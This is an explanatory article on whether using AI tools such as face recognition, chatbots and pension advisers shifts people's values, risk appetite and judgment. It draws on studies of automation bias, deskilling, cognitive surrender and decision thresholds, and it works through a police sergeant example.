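# How powerful AI tools might change the values and judgment of the people who use them

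## What would it mean for a tool to change its operator's values or judgment?

Judges read risk scores before they set bail, doctors see an algorithm's estimate beside the scan, and police officers run photographs through face recognition software. A person still makes the decision, but psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to study whether using a capable AI system for long enough changes what that person wants, or leads them to accept risks and do things they would once have refused. A tool's operator is the person who uses it to make or carry out decisions and is formally responsible for them. Value drift is a change in what an operator wants, weighs or refuses to do that lasts after the tool is taken away.

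Suppose a police sergeant reviews requests for arrest warrants. Some years ago, a detective brought in a blurry still from a bank's camera and a suspect who roughly resembled the person in it, and the sergeant sent the detective back for more evidence. Today a detective brings a similar still, a similar suspect and a face recognition match, and the sergeant signs the request. The sergeant may have come to care less about jailing an innocent person, but several more ordinary explanations could also account for the decision.

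Real arrests of this sort have reached the courts. ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) that a federal judge in Kentucky has allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue a detective who, according to the complaint, identified him as a check fraud suspect from a face match alone. Police arrested Osorio in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The complaint also alleges that department policy treated face matches only as leads. CBS News, in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counts over a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years to which the technology contributed. These cases show that the harm is real, but they don't show whether the software changed an officer's values, because a lawsuit concerns one decision by one officer, and nobody knows what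 that officer would have done with the same evidence and no software.

### Five explanations for one approval

The sergeant may have changed only a belief about the facts. A match is evidence, and someone whose values stay the same should sign more readily when the evidence improves. In both experiments in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people moved their stated beliefs toward the AI's advice but still gave some weight to their own first assessments.

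A changed belief can be a mistaken one. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) reports that a database flagged Robert Dillon as a 93% match for a suspect in a crime 300 miles from his home. A match score normally measures how similar two images are, but it is easy to misread 93% as the chance that Dillon was the offender. A search through a very large set of faces can turn up a close lookalike of someone who is not in the set. Police also had a restaurant employee who picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup. The ACLU, which is helping Dillon, argues in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* that the lineup was unreliable. It may have been, because software that searches for lookalikes will find faces that a witness confuses too. An officer who misread the score made an error about the facts, and may care about innocent people as much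 as before.

Or the sergeant might read the evidence just as before but give less weight to the harm of a wrongful arrest. Of the five explanations, only this one is value drift. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction for preferences in general, separating changes that come from a person's beliefs from changes in their basic evaluations. Someone who stops buying fluoride toothpaste on hearing that it doesn't prevent cavities still wants healthy teeth. Some philosophers hold that all apparent preference change is like this and that the underlying preferences stay fixed, which would make value drift impossible. The encyclopedia gives several arguments against this view, including that deliberately curbing one's own appetites makes little sense unless the things that motivate a person can change.

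Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice once a tool does the work. A sergeant who used to compare ears and jawlines by eye, but hasn't for three years, may no longer notice that the still shows a different man. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, distinguishes deskilling from damage to a person's values. In its example, someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost nothing important except the skill. On this account, the loss matters when the skill was integral to perceiving the world accurately or to judging and acting by one's values. For a sergeant who signs warrants, recognizing faces is that kind of skill. A sergeant whose skills are intact can still sign a mistaken warrant because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation,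 or to miss what it does not flag, without adequate checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

A change in the sergeant's situation would explain the new behavior equally well. Perhaps the chief has ordered more arrests, or forty requests now arrive each day instead of ten, or anyone who overrules the software has to write a memo explaining why. Without the order or the memo requirement, the sergeant would go back to behaving as before.

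Finally, a different person may hold the job. The example of the sergeant rules this out by following one individual, but an organisation usually sees only the overall approval rate. That rate can rise without anyone changing if sceptical sergeants retire and people who like the software replace them. Comparisons of new and experienced users have the same problem. The Decoder reported Anthropic data showing that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy. Because this compares different people, it can't show whether users relax as they learn what the agent can do or whether those who dislike giving up control stop using it before they become experienced.

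### What could drift

A tool could change its operator's goals, risk appetite or moral restraint. Goals are what the operator is trying to bring about; a sergeant who joined the police to keep people safe might come to care mostly about clearing cases. Risk appetite is how large a chance of loss or harm a person accepts for a given gain. Moral restraint is holding back from an act because it is wrong, even when it would be advantageous or somebody has ordered it. Each can change without the others. A sergeant could keep the same goals but tolerate more wrongful arrests in pursuing them, or could remain cautious about evidence but lose the scruple against lying to a suspect's family.

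Other writers use "drift" more broadly. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework and conjectures for research, defines it as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline. The shift can be in people's beliefs, in what they accept as adequate evidence or in how often they check an AI system's output. This definition suits the paper's aim of helping users notice such shifts, but it is too broad for asking about values, because a person who gradually learns something true from a chatbot would also count as drifting.

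Sharma and colleagues divide the question more finely, asking whether an AI system has left a person with inaccurate beliefs, with value judgments that are not authentically their own, or with actions that do not fit their values. Consider someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly persuade them that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might press them into ranking economic needs above the forest without misstating any facts. Or it might draft a public comment that does not express what they think, which they send because they are short of time. Only the second case affects the person's values, and it would count as drift only if the new ranking outlasted the conversation.

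### The threshold model

A little arithmetic makes the difference between belief and value exact. It comes from medicine, where doctors often have to treat before they are certain of the diagnosis; *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Let p be the chance that the operator is right, B the gain if right, and C the harm if wrong. Refusing counts as zero. The operator acts when the expected gain exceeds the expected harm:

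p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which is how sure a person must be before acting, given how they weigh the gain from being right against the harm of being wrong. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B.

Suppose the sergeant at first feels that a wrongful arrest is nine times as bad as a rightful one is good. Then C = 9B, and the threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. From the blurry still and the plausible suspect, the sergeant estimates p = 0.85 and refuses to sign. Two changes could lead the sergeant to sign. The face match may raise the estimate to 0.92, which is above the old threshold. Or the estimate may stay at 0.85 while the sergeant comes to feel that a wrongful arrest is only four times as bad as a rightful one is good. Then C = 4B, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80, and 0.85 is enough. In this second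 case, the highest chance of a wrongful arrest that the sergeant will accept has doubled, from one in ten to one in five.

(A sergeant who comes to value arrests 2.25 times as much, and who minds the wrongful ones as much as ever, lands on the same 0.80. The threshold reveals the ratio and cannot show whether the goal grew or the harm shrank.)

A researcher can tell a changed belief from a changed weight by holding the belief fixed. They could give the sergeant written cases, without the software, that each state the probability that the suspect is the offender, and find the probability at which the sergeant starts approving arrests. A sergeant whose estimate rose because of the match will still refuse at 0.85, while one who now minds wrongful arrests less will approve.

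Fear of blame complicates this. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision-maker who suffers an extra personal loss for an error made against an algorithm's recommendation, such as a judge who releases a defendant whom the algorithm recommended jailing. If the sergeant faces the same kind of extra loss, D, then when the software recommends an arrest, the loss from failing to arrest a guilty suspect rises to B + D, and the threshold falls to C / (B + D + C). With C = 9B and D = 1.25B, the threshold is 0.80, just as it would be if the sergeant cared less about the innocent.

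| What happened | p | C | Threshold | Decision with the tool | Written case at 0.85, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.85 | 9B | 0.90 | (no tool) refuses | refuses |
| The match raised the estimate | 0.92 | 9B | 0.90 | signs | refuses |
| The felt weight of harm fell | 0.85 | 4B | 0.80 | signs | signs |
| Overruling the tool became costly | 0.85 | 9B | 0.80 | signs | refuses |

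McLaughlin and Spiess describe the effect of a recommendation as a change in preferences. They suggest it could come from institutional pressure, such as the threat of an audit, or from people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly when it is measured against a default. Either way, the effect depends on there being a recommendation to go against, so it is a feature of the situation, and a department could remove it by changing the rules or the screen.

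Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested whether people decide this way. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a lung clot or a relapse of leukaemia, and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. As the model predicts, fewer participants chose to treat when the threshold was higher. But a version of the model that mixed calculation with intuition and anticipated regret fitted the answers better than the plain one. So B and C are best read as felt weights, which can change without anyone revising an official estimate of harm. The sample was small and the patients were imaginary, so this evidence is only enough to make the model usable.

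Medical researchers also infer thresholds from choices. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* did so with clinicians who judged patients with different likelihoods of flu. Stating the probability outright also helps, because if the sergeant has to guess p, a bad guess will look like a strange threshold. Doctors estimate probabilities poorly, which led Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, to work from treatment recommendations instead.

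An experiment on AI advice shows how easily values and judgment get confused. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. The researchers separately measured how well people told real themes from false ones and how much evidence they required before accepting a theme. People who saw recommendations required less evidence than people who worked alone, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A third group, who explored the evidence with AI help but got no recommendation, required about as much evidence as people who worked alone.

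That is a real shift in judgment, and an accuracy check would have missed it, but it is weak evidence about values. Accepting a false theme in a word puzzle harms nobody, so the experiment could hardly show people coming to care less about harm. Participants may well have counted the recommendation as evidence and so needed less evidence from the words themselves. The recommendations were also present throughout, so the experiment could not show what standard people would have applied after the recommendations stopped.

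### What the model leaves out

The model's largest omission is absolute refusal. When p = 1, the expected harm of being wrong is zero, so acting is always the better choice under the model, however large C is. Yet a sergeant may refuse to beat a confession out of a suspect who is certainly guilty, because the refusal doesn't depend on the chance of error. The sergeant could lose this moral restraint completely while keeping an arrest threshold of 0.90, and a test based only on stated probabilities would miss the change. The tester also has to ask which acts the operator would refuse even when certain of the facts.

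The simple model also has only two options, but the sergeant in the example originally chose a third, asking for more evidence. Medical versions allow for this with two thresholds. The influenza paper cites earlier American work that put them at 5% and 55%. Doctors neither test nor treat below 5%, test between 5% and 55%, and treat at once above 55%. A tool might make a second witness seem unnecessary without changing the sergeant's view of wrongful arrest.

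Beliefs and values can also influence each other. *The threshold model revisited* considers cases in which the probabilities and the values at stake are not independent. A sergeant who badly wants an arrest may find the match more convincing for that reason. The rise in p would then be real, but it would result from changed goals. So even when only the belief seems to have changed, the values may have changed too.

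### Three marks of real drift

Real drift persists, shows without the tool, and appears in tasks that the tool never touched.

A change in values has to persist, which distinguishes it from a mood or a passing shift in emphasis. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults wrote advice on three personal dilemmas and filled in a values questionnaire after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, most of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed not to recommend anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written text. The conversations moved people's priorities toward personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, compared with reading the text. After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. Without that last measurement, it would have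 looked as if a ten-minute chat had changed people's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports moral judgments that were still shifted after 14 days, but its chatbot was trying to persuade people.

Testing operators without the tool removes its recommendation and the consequences of defying it. But it doesn't rule out lost skill, which lasts as long as a changed value and shows up most clearly when the software is off. A sergeant who has forgotten how to compare faces will still do worse on an unaided photograph next year. Giving the sergeant a stated probability of a match instead of a photograph helps, because the test then doesn't depend on comparing faces.

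Whether a change spreads to other tasks matters because values, as Sharma and colleagues define them, following the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, are guiding principles that hold across situations, while preferences operate only in specific instances. If the sergeant signs too easily on face matches but is as careful as ever with everything else, the more likely explanation is a habit formed around one piece of software. If the sergeant has also begun to accept weaker evidence in disciplinary complaints against junior officers, where no software was ever involved, that habit doesn't explain the change. Pressure from a new chief who wants quick results everywhere still could, so the orders and the workload have to be the same in both comparisons.

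## Do people stop using their own judgment when a machine advises them?

Automation bias persists even after people have been warned that the machine makes mistakes, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, as when the sergeant signs a warrant because of a false face match. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it. If the sergeant stops reading the addresses in the paperwork because the software usually catches the wrong ones, a wrong address will eventually get through.

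Neither error requires value drift, though someone who leaves enough judgments to a tool might eventually lose the ability to make them.

### Errors in the flight simulator

Much of the early research came from aviation, where computers were taking over the monitoring of aircraft systems. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 such events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map never did.

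Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for the others. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer among the 12 that it got wrong. The abstract of the published version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. On these figures, the aid does more harm than good if a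 mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the other 88.

On average, the students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had let them offload responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation among 39 people who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and some of them may have been excusing mistakes they suspected they had made.

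Professionals make these errors too. In a simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this intervention, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. Operators may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell their organisation that they checked.

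*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and explained the errors mainly in terms of attention. People monitor an automated task poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's simulator. If this explanation is right, busy operators can make these errors while caring about the outcome as much as ever. The review found automation bias in experts and novices, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

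People make omission errors with chatbots, as they did with cockpit displays. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. They offered participants a plan written by ChatGPT, after removing a key step from it. The instructions warned that such systems make mistakes, and the most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to leave out the step the researchers had removed. In a second experiment, the researchers gave advice to randomly chosen participants, which raised their confidence in both themselves and the AI.

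### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School think people can rely on chatbots more thoroughly than they could on cockpit aids. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they call it cognitive surrender when a person adopts an AI system's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands a limited task to a tool, such as arithmetic to a calculator, and keeps control of the reasoning.

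Researchers tested this with 1,372 people and seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions randomly made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

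In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those who had the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident on average (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

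The 79.8% figure overstates how suggestible people were. The faulty chatbot gave the intuitive answer, so many of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles it got wrong, so if it affected only those who consulted it, every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer correct answers, which is still a large effect. But the chatbot was right about half the time, and across the puzzles it got right and those it got wrong, people's accuracy averaged about 51%, slightly better than they managed alone.

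In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds to solve each puzzle. In the third, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they were right.

| Experiment and condition | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
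| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second, 30-second limit | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

(For the second experiment, the two columns on the right cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice, which makes the gap between them look wider than in the other rows.)

Time pressure lowered accuracy in every condition, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. People consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles with the time limit and 53.9% without it, so time pressure did not make them use it more. For those who used it, correct answers from the chatbot more than offset the accuracy lost to time pressure.

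Payment and feedback raised the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and people also followed its right answers slightly more often. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and the gap in their accuracy between puzzles where the chatbot was right and puzzles where it was wrong barely narrowed, from about 38 points to about 36. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of them helped.

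People working without the chatbot improved even more with payment and feedback, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Many participants evidently could have reasoned better but did not try on a puzzle that meant nothing to them. Some of what looks like surrender in these experiments is therefore ordinary lack of effort, and a sergeant deciding whether to jail someone has more reason to try. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the experiments demonstrated the phenomenon clearly but did not fully describe how people use AI.

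### Fewer people say "I don't know"

When the sergeant in the example first saw a blurry still, he or she asked for more evidence. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people decline to judge, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian animated film. They chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

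In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the AI declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. Later experiments paid 10 cents for a right answer, deducted 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining. When every question came with a reminder of these stakes, people without AI declined 41% of the time and people with it 8%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unasked, as AI summaries do in search engines. With money at stake, people without AI declined 39% of the time and people with it 7%.

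The advice increased people's losses. In the first experiment with money, people without AI got 33% of the questions right, declined 21% and got 46% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 8 cents over six questions. People with AI got 17% right and declined 2%, for a loss of about 38 cents. In the conditions without money, 27.5% of answers were right without AI and 9.2% with it, so the AI didn't only fill gaps in people's knowledge. Some people must have given up a correct answer, or one they would have reached, for a wrong one.

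Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. Their confidence data also fit a simpler account. When a right answer gains 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10, the decision threshold from the previous section is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.50, so a person who wants the money should answer only when more than 50% sure. With money at stake, average confidence was 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it. People who are 73.5% sure ought to answer, and their threshold need not have moved at all. They had acquired a false belief about how much they knew. (People without AI answered most questions at an average confidence well under 50, so few of them can have been applying the rule strictly.)

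Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain their result, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what the participants had reason to believe, and they did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make the model fail. Other current models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. The experiments show that people will accept a confident answer on a subject they know little about. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

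### When people distrust the machine

Older research found the opposite tendency. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to stake a bonus on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. People also give too little weight to advice from other people. Marcoccia and colleagues cite evidence that people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's estimate, although moving halfway would make them more accurate.

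Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore then found in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with Dietvorst's result, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail and most of Logg's had not. Participants in the first cognitive surrender experiment also got no sign that the chatbot was failing. When Shaw and Nave told people after each puzzle whether their answer was right, they rejected more of the wrong advice, as algorithm aversion would predict. But they also accepted more of the right advice, which a general distrust of the chatbot would have made them less likely to do.

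Reliance also varies with what people know about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then showed some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those who knew the most. The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an operator less careful, but the experiment did not test the effect of teaching people about AI, and those who know a lot about it differ from others in many other ways.

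Later that year, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explained in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* what this means for policies that rely on a human in the loop, where a person must approve an automated system's action before it takes effect. If that person tends to approve whatever the system proposes, the approval gives little control, which matters most when the system recommends whom to attack. Newer chatbot experiments have focused more on trust than on knowledge. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a short intelligence test, were better at resisting them.

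### When it makes sense not to check

Checking takes time, and a person who checks everything may be wasting it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Suppose a tool errs once in 200 cases, an error costs 1,000, and a check catches 80% of errors. The units can be dollars or any other measure of harm. The average check then saves

1/200 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 4

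Checking all 200 cases prevents an expected loss of 800, so a check is worth making only if it costs less than 4. At 10 per check, checking them all costs 2,000.

The average can mislead, because errors are rarely spread evenly. If the tool errs on one in ten of the blurry stills, checking a blurry still is worth 80, so a sensible sergeant would check those and accept most of the sharp ones without checking. A negligent sergeant who checks nothing might have only a slightly lower overall checking rate.

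The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. The person wrongly arrested bears most of the 1,000. A sergeant who takes only a tenth of that loss into account will value a check at 0.40 and skip nearly all of them. This might happen because the department never tells sergeants about wrongful arrests, or because this sergeant has come to care less about them. In the second case the sergeant's values have changed, but checking would fall by the same amount if the software had instead become ten times more accurate.

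The value of a check also depends on the sergeant's skill. If the sergeant gets worse at recognizing faces, until a check catches only 40% of errors, the check is worth 2 instead of 4. The sergeant then has less reason to check, gets less practice and may become worse still. Each step is reasonable given the one before, but the sergeant could end up unable to check the software at all.

### Does the ability decay?

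The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

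A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study cannot show that lost skill caused it, because it was observational and had no comparison group of centers that never adopted AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose from 795 to nearly 1,400, so the doctors may have been more hurried. They found adenomas in only about 25% of the colonoscopies they performed with AI, which is lower than their unaided rate before AI was introduced. Since the tool is supposed to increase detection, this suggests that something besides skill had changed. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had done thousands of procedures to lose an ability. They may still have been able to spot growths as well as before, but have become used to waiting for the software to point them out.

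Students face a different danger because they may never acquire the skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on math problems and how much they learned from them. It contrasts this with calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which made narrow tasks faster without the same loss of knowledge, and attributes the difference to the distinction between offloading and surrender. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. Police sergeants hired after the software arrived would have a similar problem, and comparing each sergeant with their own past performance would not reveal it.

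Nave told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, that critical thinking is a kind of muscle. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had made a similar argument about moral judgment in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that people learn to act well through practice, much as they learn a craft. Knowing a rule such as "be fair" is not enough, because seeing what fairness requires in a particular case takes experience of many cases. If machines take over the situations in which people get this experience, the skill may weaken or never form, as many craft skills did when factories automated. Vallor's examples include automated weapons and robots that care for the sick. The "upskilling" in the title refers to Vallor's view that technology could also support moral practice, depending on how people design and use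 it.

Vallor treats moral skill as necessary for good character but not sufficient. A sergeant could see exactly what fairness requires and not care. A sergeant could also care about fairness as much as ever but no longer notice that a confession came from an exhausted teenager who would have agreed to anything. That sergeant would sign an unjust warrant because of a lost moral skill, without any value drift.

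There are two reasons to doubt that the loss of moral skill would be so serious. First, people make moral judgments all day, at home and with colleagues, and software that screens warrants leaves most of this practice untouched. This helps only if moral skill carries over well from one setting to another, and many skills don't. Second, sergeants who sign warrants may have had less skill to lose than the argument assumes, because a skill improves fastest when people learn of their mistakes, and a sergeant may never hear that a suspect was innocent.

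Vallor's case is philosophical and not based on measurements. The colonoscopy study counted adenomas and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* concerned mathematics, so neither measured moral skill. Shaw and Nave list moral judgment among the subjects that future experiments should cover. If anyone has measured the moral skill of the same operators before and after they began using AI, the result has not yet entered this debate. To test this, a researcher could have sergeants review a file containing the teenager's confession without any software and see who notices the problem. The researcher could then point it out to those who missed it and ask whether they would still sign. Those who refuse still have the restraint, but have lost the skill or never had it. Those who would sign anyway may never have had the restraint, so the researcher would also need a measurement from before the software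 arrived.

### Deference and value drift

The cognitive surrender experiments happen to include a small test of whether deference, like value drift, outlasts the tool. In the second and third experiments, every participant had to solve one puzzle without the chatbot, at a random point in the series. Without time pressure or payment, they solved 46.9% and 42.4% of these puzzles, close to the 45.8% solved by people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but it gives no sign that people still failed to reason for themselves once the chatbot was unavailable. They had used it for only minutes, though, so the result may not hold for an operator who uses a tool for years.

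The effects of money support the same conclusion. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude from them that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity to do so. A few cents per question would be unlikely to restore a lost ability. People's values may also have changed, since unwillingness to make an effort can reflect what a person cares about. But answering film trivia and logic puzzles couldn't harm anyone, so the experiments could not have detected a change in how much participants minded harming someone.

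Deference can also hide value drift. If a sergeant signs every warrant that the software recommends and refuses all the others, a reader of the record can infer the software's threshold but not the sergeant's. The sergeant could come to care far less about innocent suspects without changing any decisions, and nobody would find out until the software failed or the department took it away.

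## Does AI advice change how much risk people accept?

Researchers can measure how far pension savers move toward a recommendation because savers can follow it in part, whereas a sergeant can only sign or refuse a warrant.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bear the investment risk of their own workplace pensions. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility (how widely returns swing around their average). They then saw an AI system's portfolio next to their own and could revise their choice. They earned a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won, based on how their final portfolio performed in a computer simulation.

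A random half of the participants saw an aggressive portfolio, with 30% of the money in very-high-risk products and 20% in low-risk ones. The others saw a conservative portfolio, with 10% in very-high-risk products and 40% in low-risk ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo produced the aggressive portfolio and its GPT-4o the conservative one, from the same table and the same request for high returns with low volatility. Participants knew that the advice came from an AI system, but not which model. A saver who switches from one version of a chatbot to another could get very different advice about risk without realising it.

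After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved toward the recommendation, on average about halfway. A short explanation of the reasoning, which half the participants saw, had no detectable effect on how much of the advice they took.

### Measuring how much advice gets through

Choi and colleagues' main result is that about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. They call this share the pass-through.

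Suppose there are only three funds. The conservative advice is 60% cash, 30% bonds and 10% shares, and the aggressive advice is 20% cash, 30% bonds and 50% shares. Going from the conservative to the aggressive advice lowers cash by 40 percentage points, leaves bonds unchanged and raises shares by 40 points.

People who get the conservative advice end up, on average, with 50% cash, 30% bonds and 20% shares, which differs from that advice by −10, 0 and +10. To find their position on the line between the two recommendations, multiply each of these differences by the matching change, add the results and divide by the sum of the squared changes:

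[(−10 × −40) + (0 × 0) + (10 × 40)] / (40² + 0² + 40²) = 800 / 3,200 = 0.25

A position of 0 matches the conservative advice, and 1 matches the aggressive advice. If people who get the aggressive advice end up with 35% cash, 30% bonds and 35% shares, the same calculation puts them at 2,000 / 3,200 = 0.625. The pass-through is the difference between the two groups' positions, 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375. In this simple case, comparing only shares gives the same result, because the groups' holdings differ by 15 percentage points and the recommendations by 40 (15 / 40 = 0.375).

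Choi and colleagues estimated a pass-through of 0.368 (95% confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433) with eleven products, after adjusting for each person's first portfolio. Most people moved part of the way toward the advice, and about a fifth did not move at all, so the estimate is not the share of people who followed it.

| Feature of the portfolio | Gap between the recommendations | Resulting gap between final portfolios | Pass-through |
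|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly return | 3.12 points | 1.22 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.26 points | 2.15 points | 34% |
| Money in high-risk or very-high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Money in very-high-risk products alone | 20 points | 8.1 points | 40% |

The aggressive advice therefore led people to take more risk than the conservative advice did, in return for a higher expected gain. It did not detectably improve the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return above that of a safe product, divided by the portfolio's volatility. The two recommended portfolios had similar Sharpe ratios, and which was higher depended on how closely the researchers assumed the products' returns move together. Neither portfolio was clearly better, so the choice between them depended largely on how much risk a person wanted.

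Among participants who revised, those given the aggressive advice took more risk than they had at first, and those given the conservative advice took less. The experiment therefore gives no sign that AI advice pushes people toward risk in general. Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how AI advice compares with none. The models date from spring 2024, and people may follow newer ones more or less closely.

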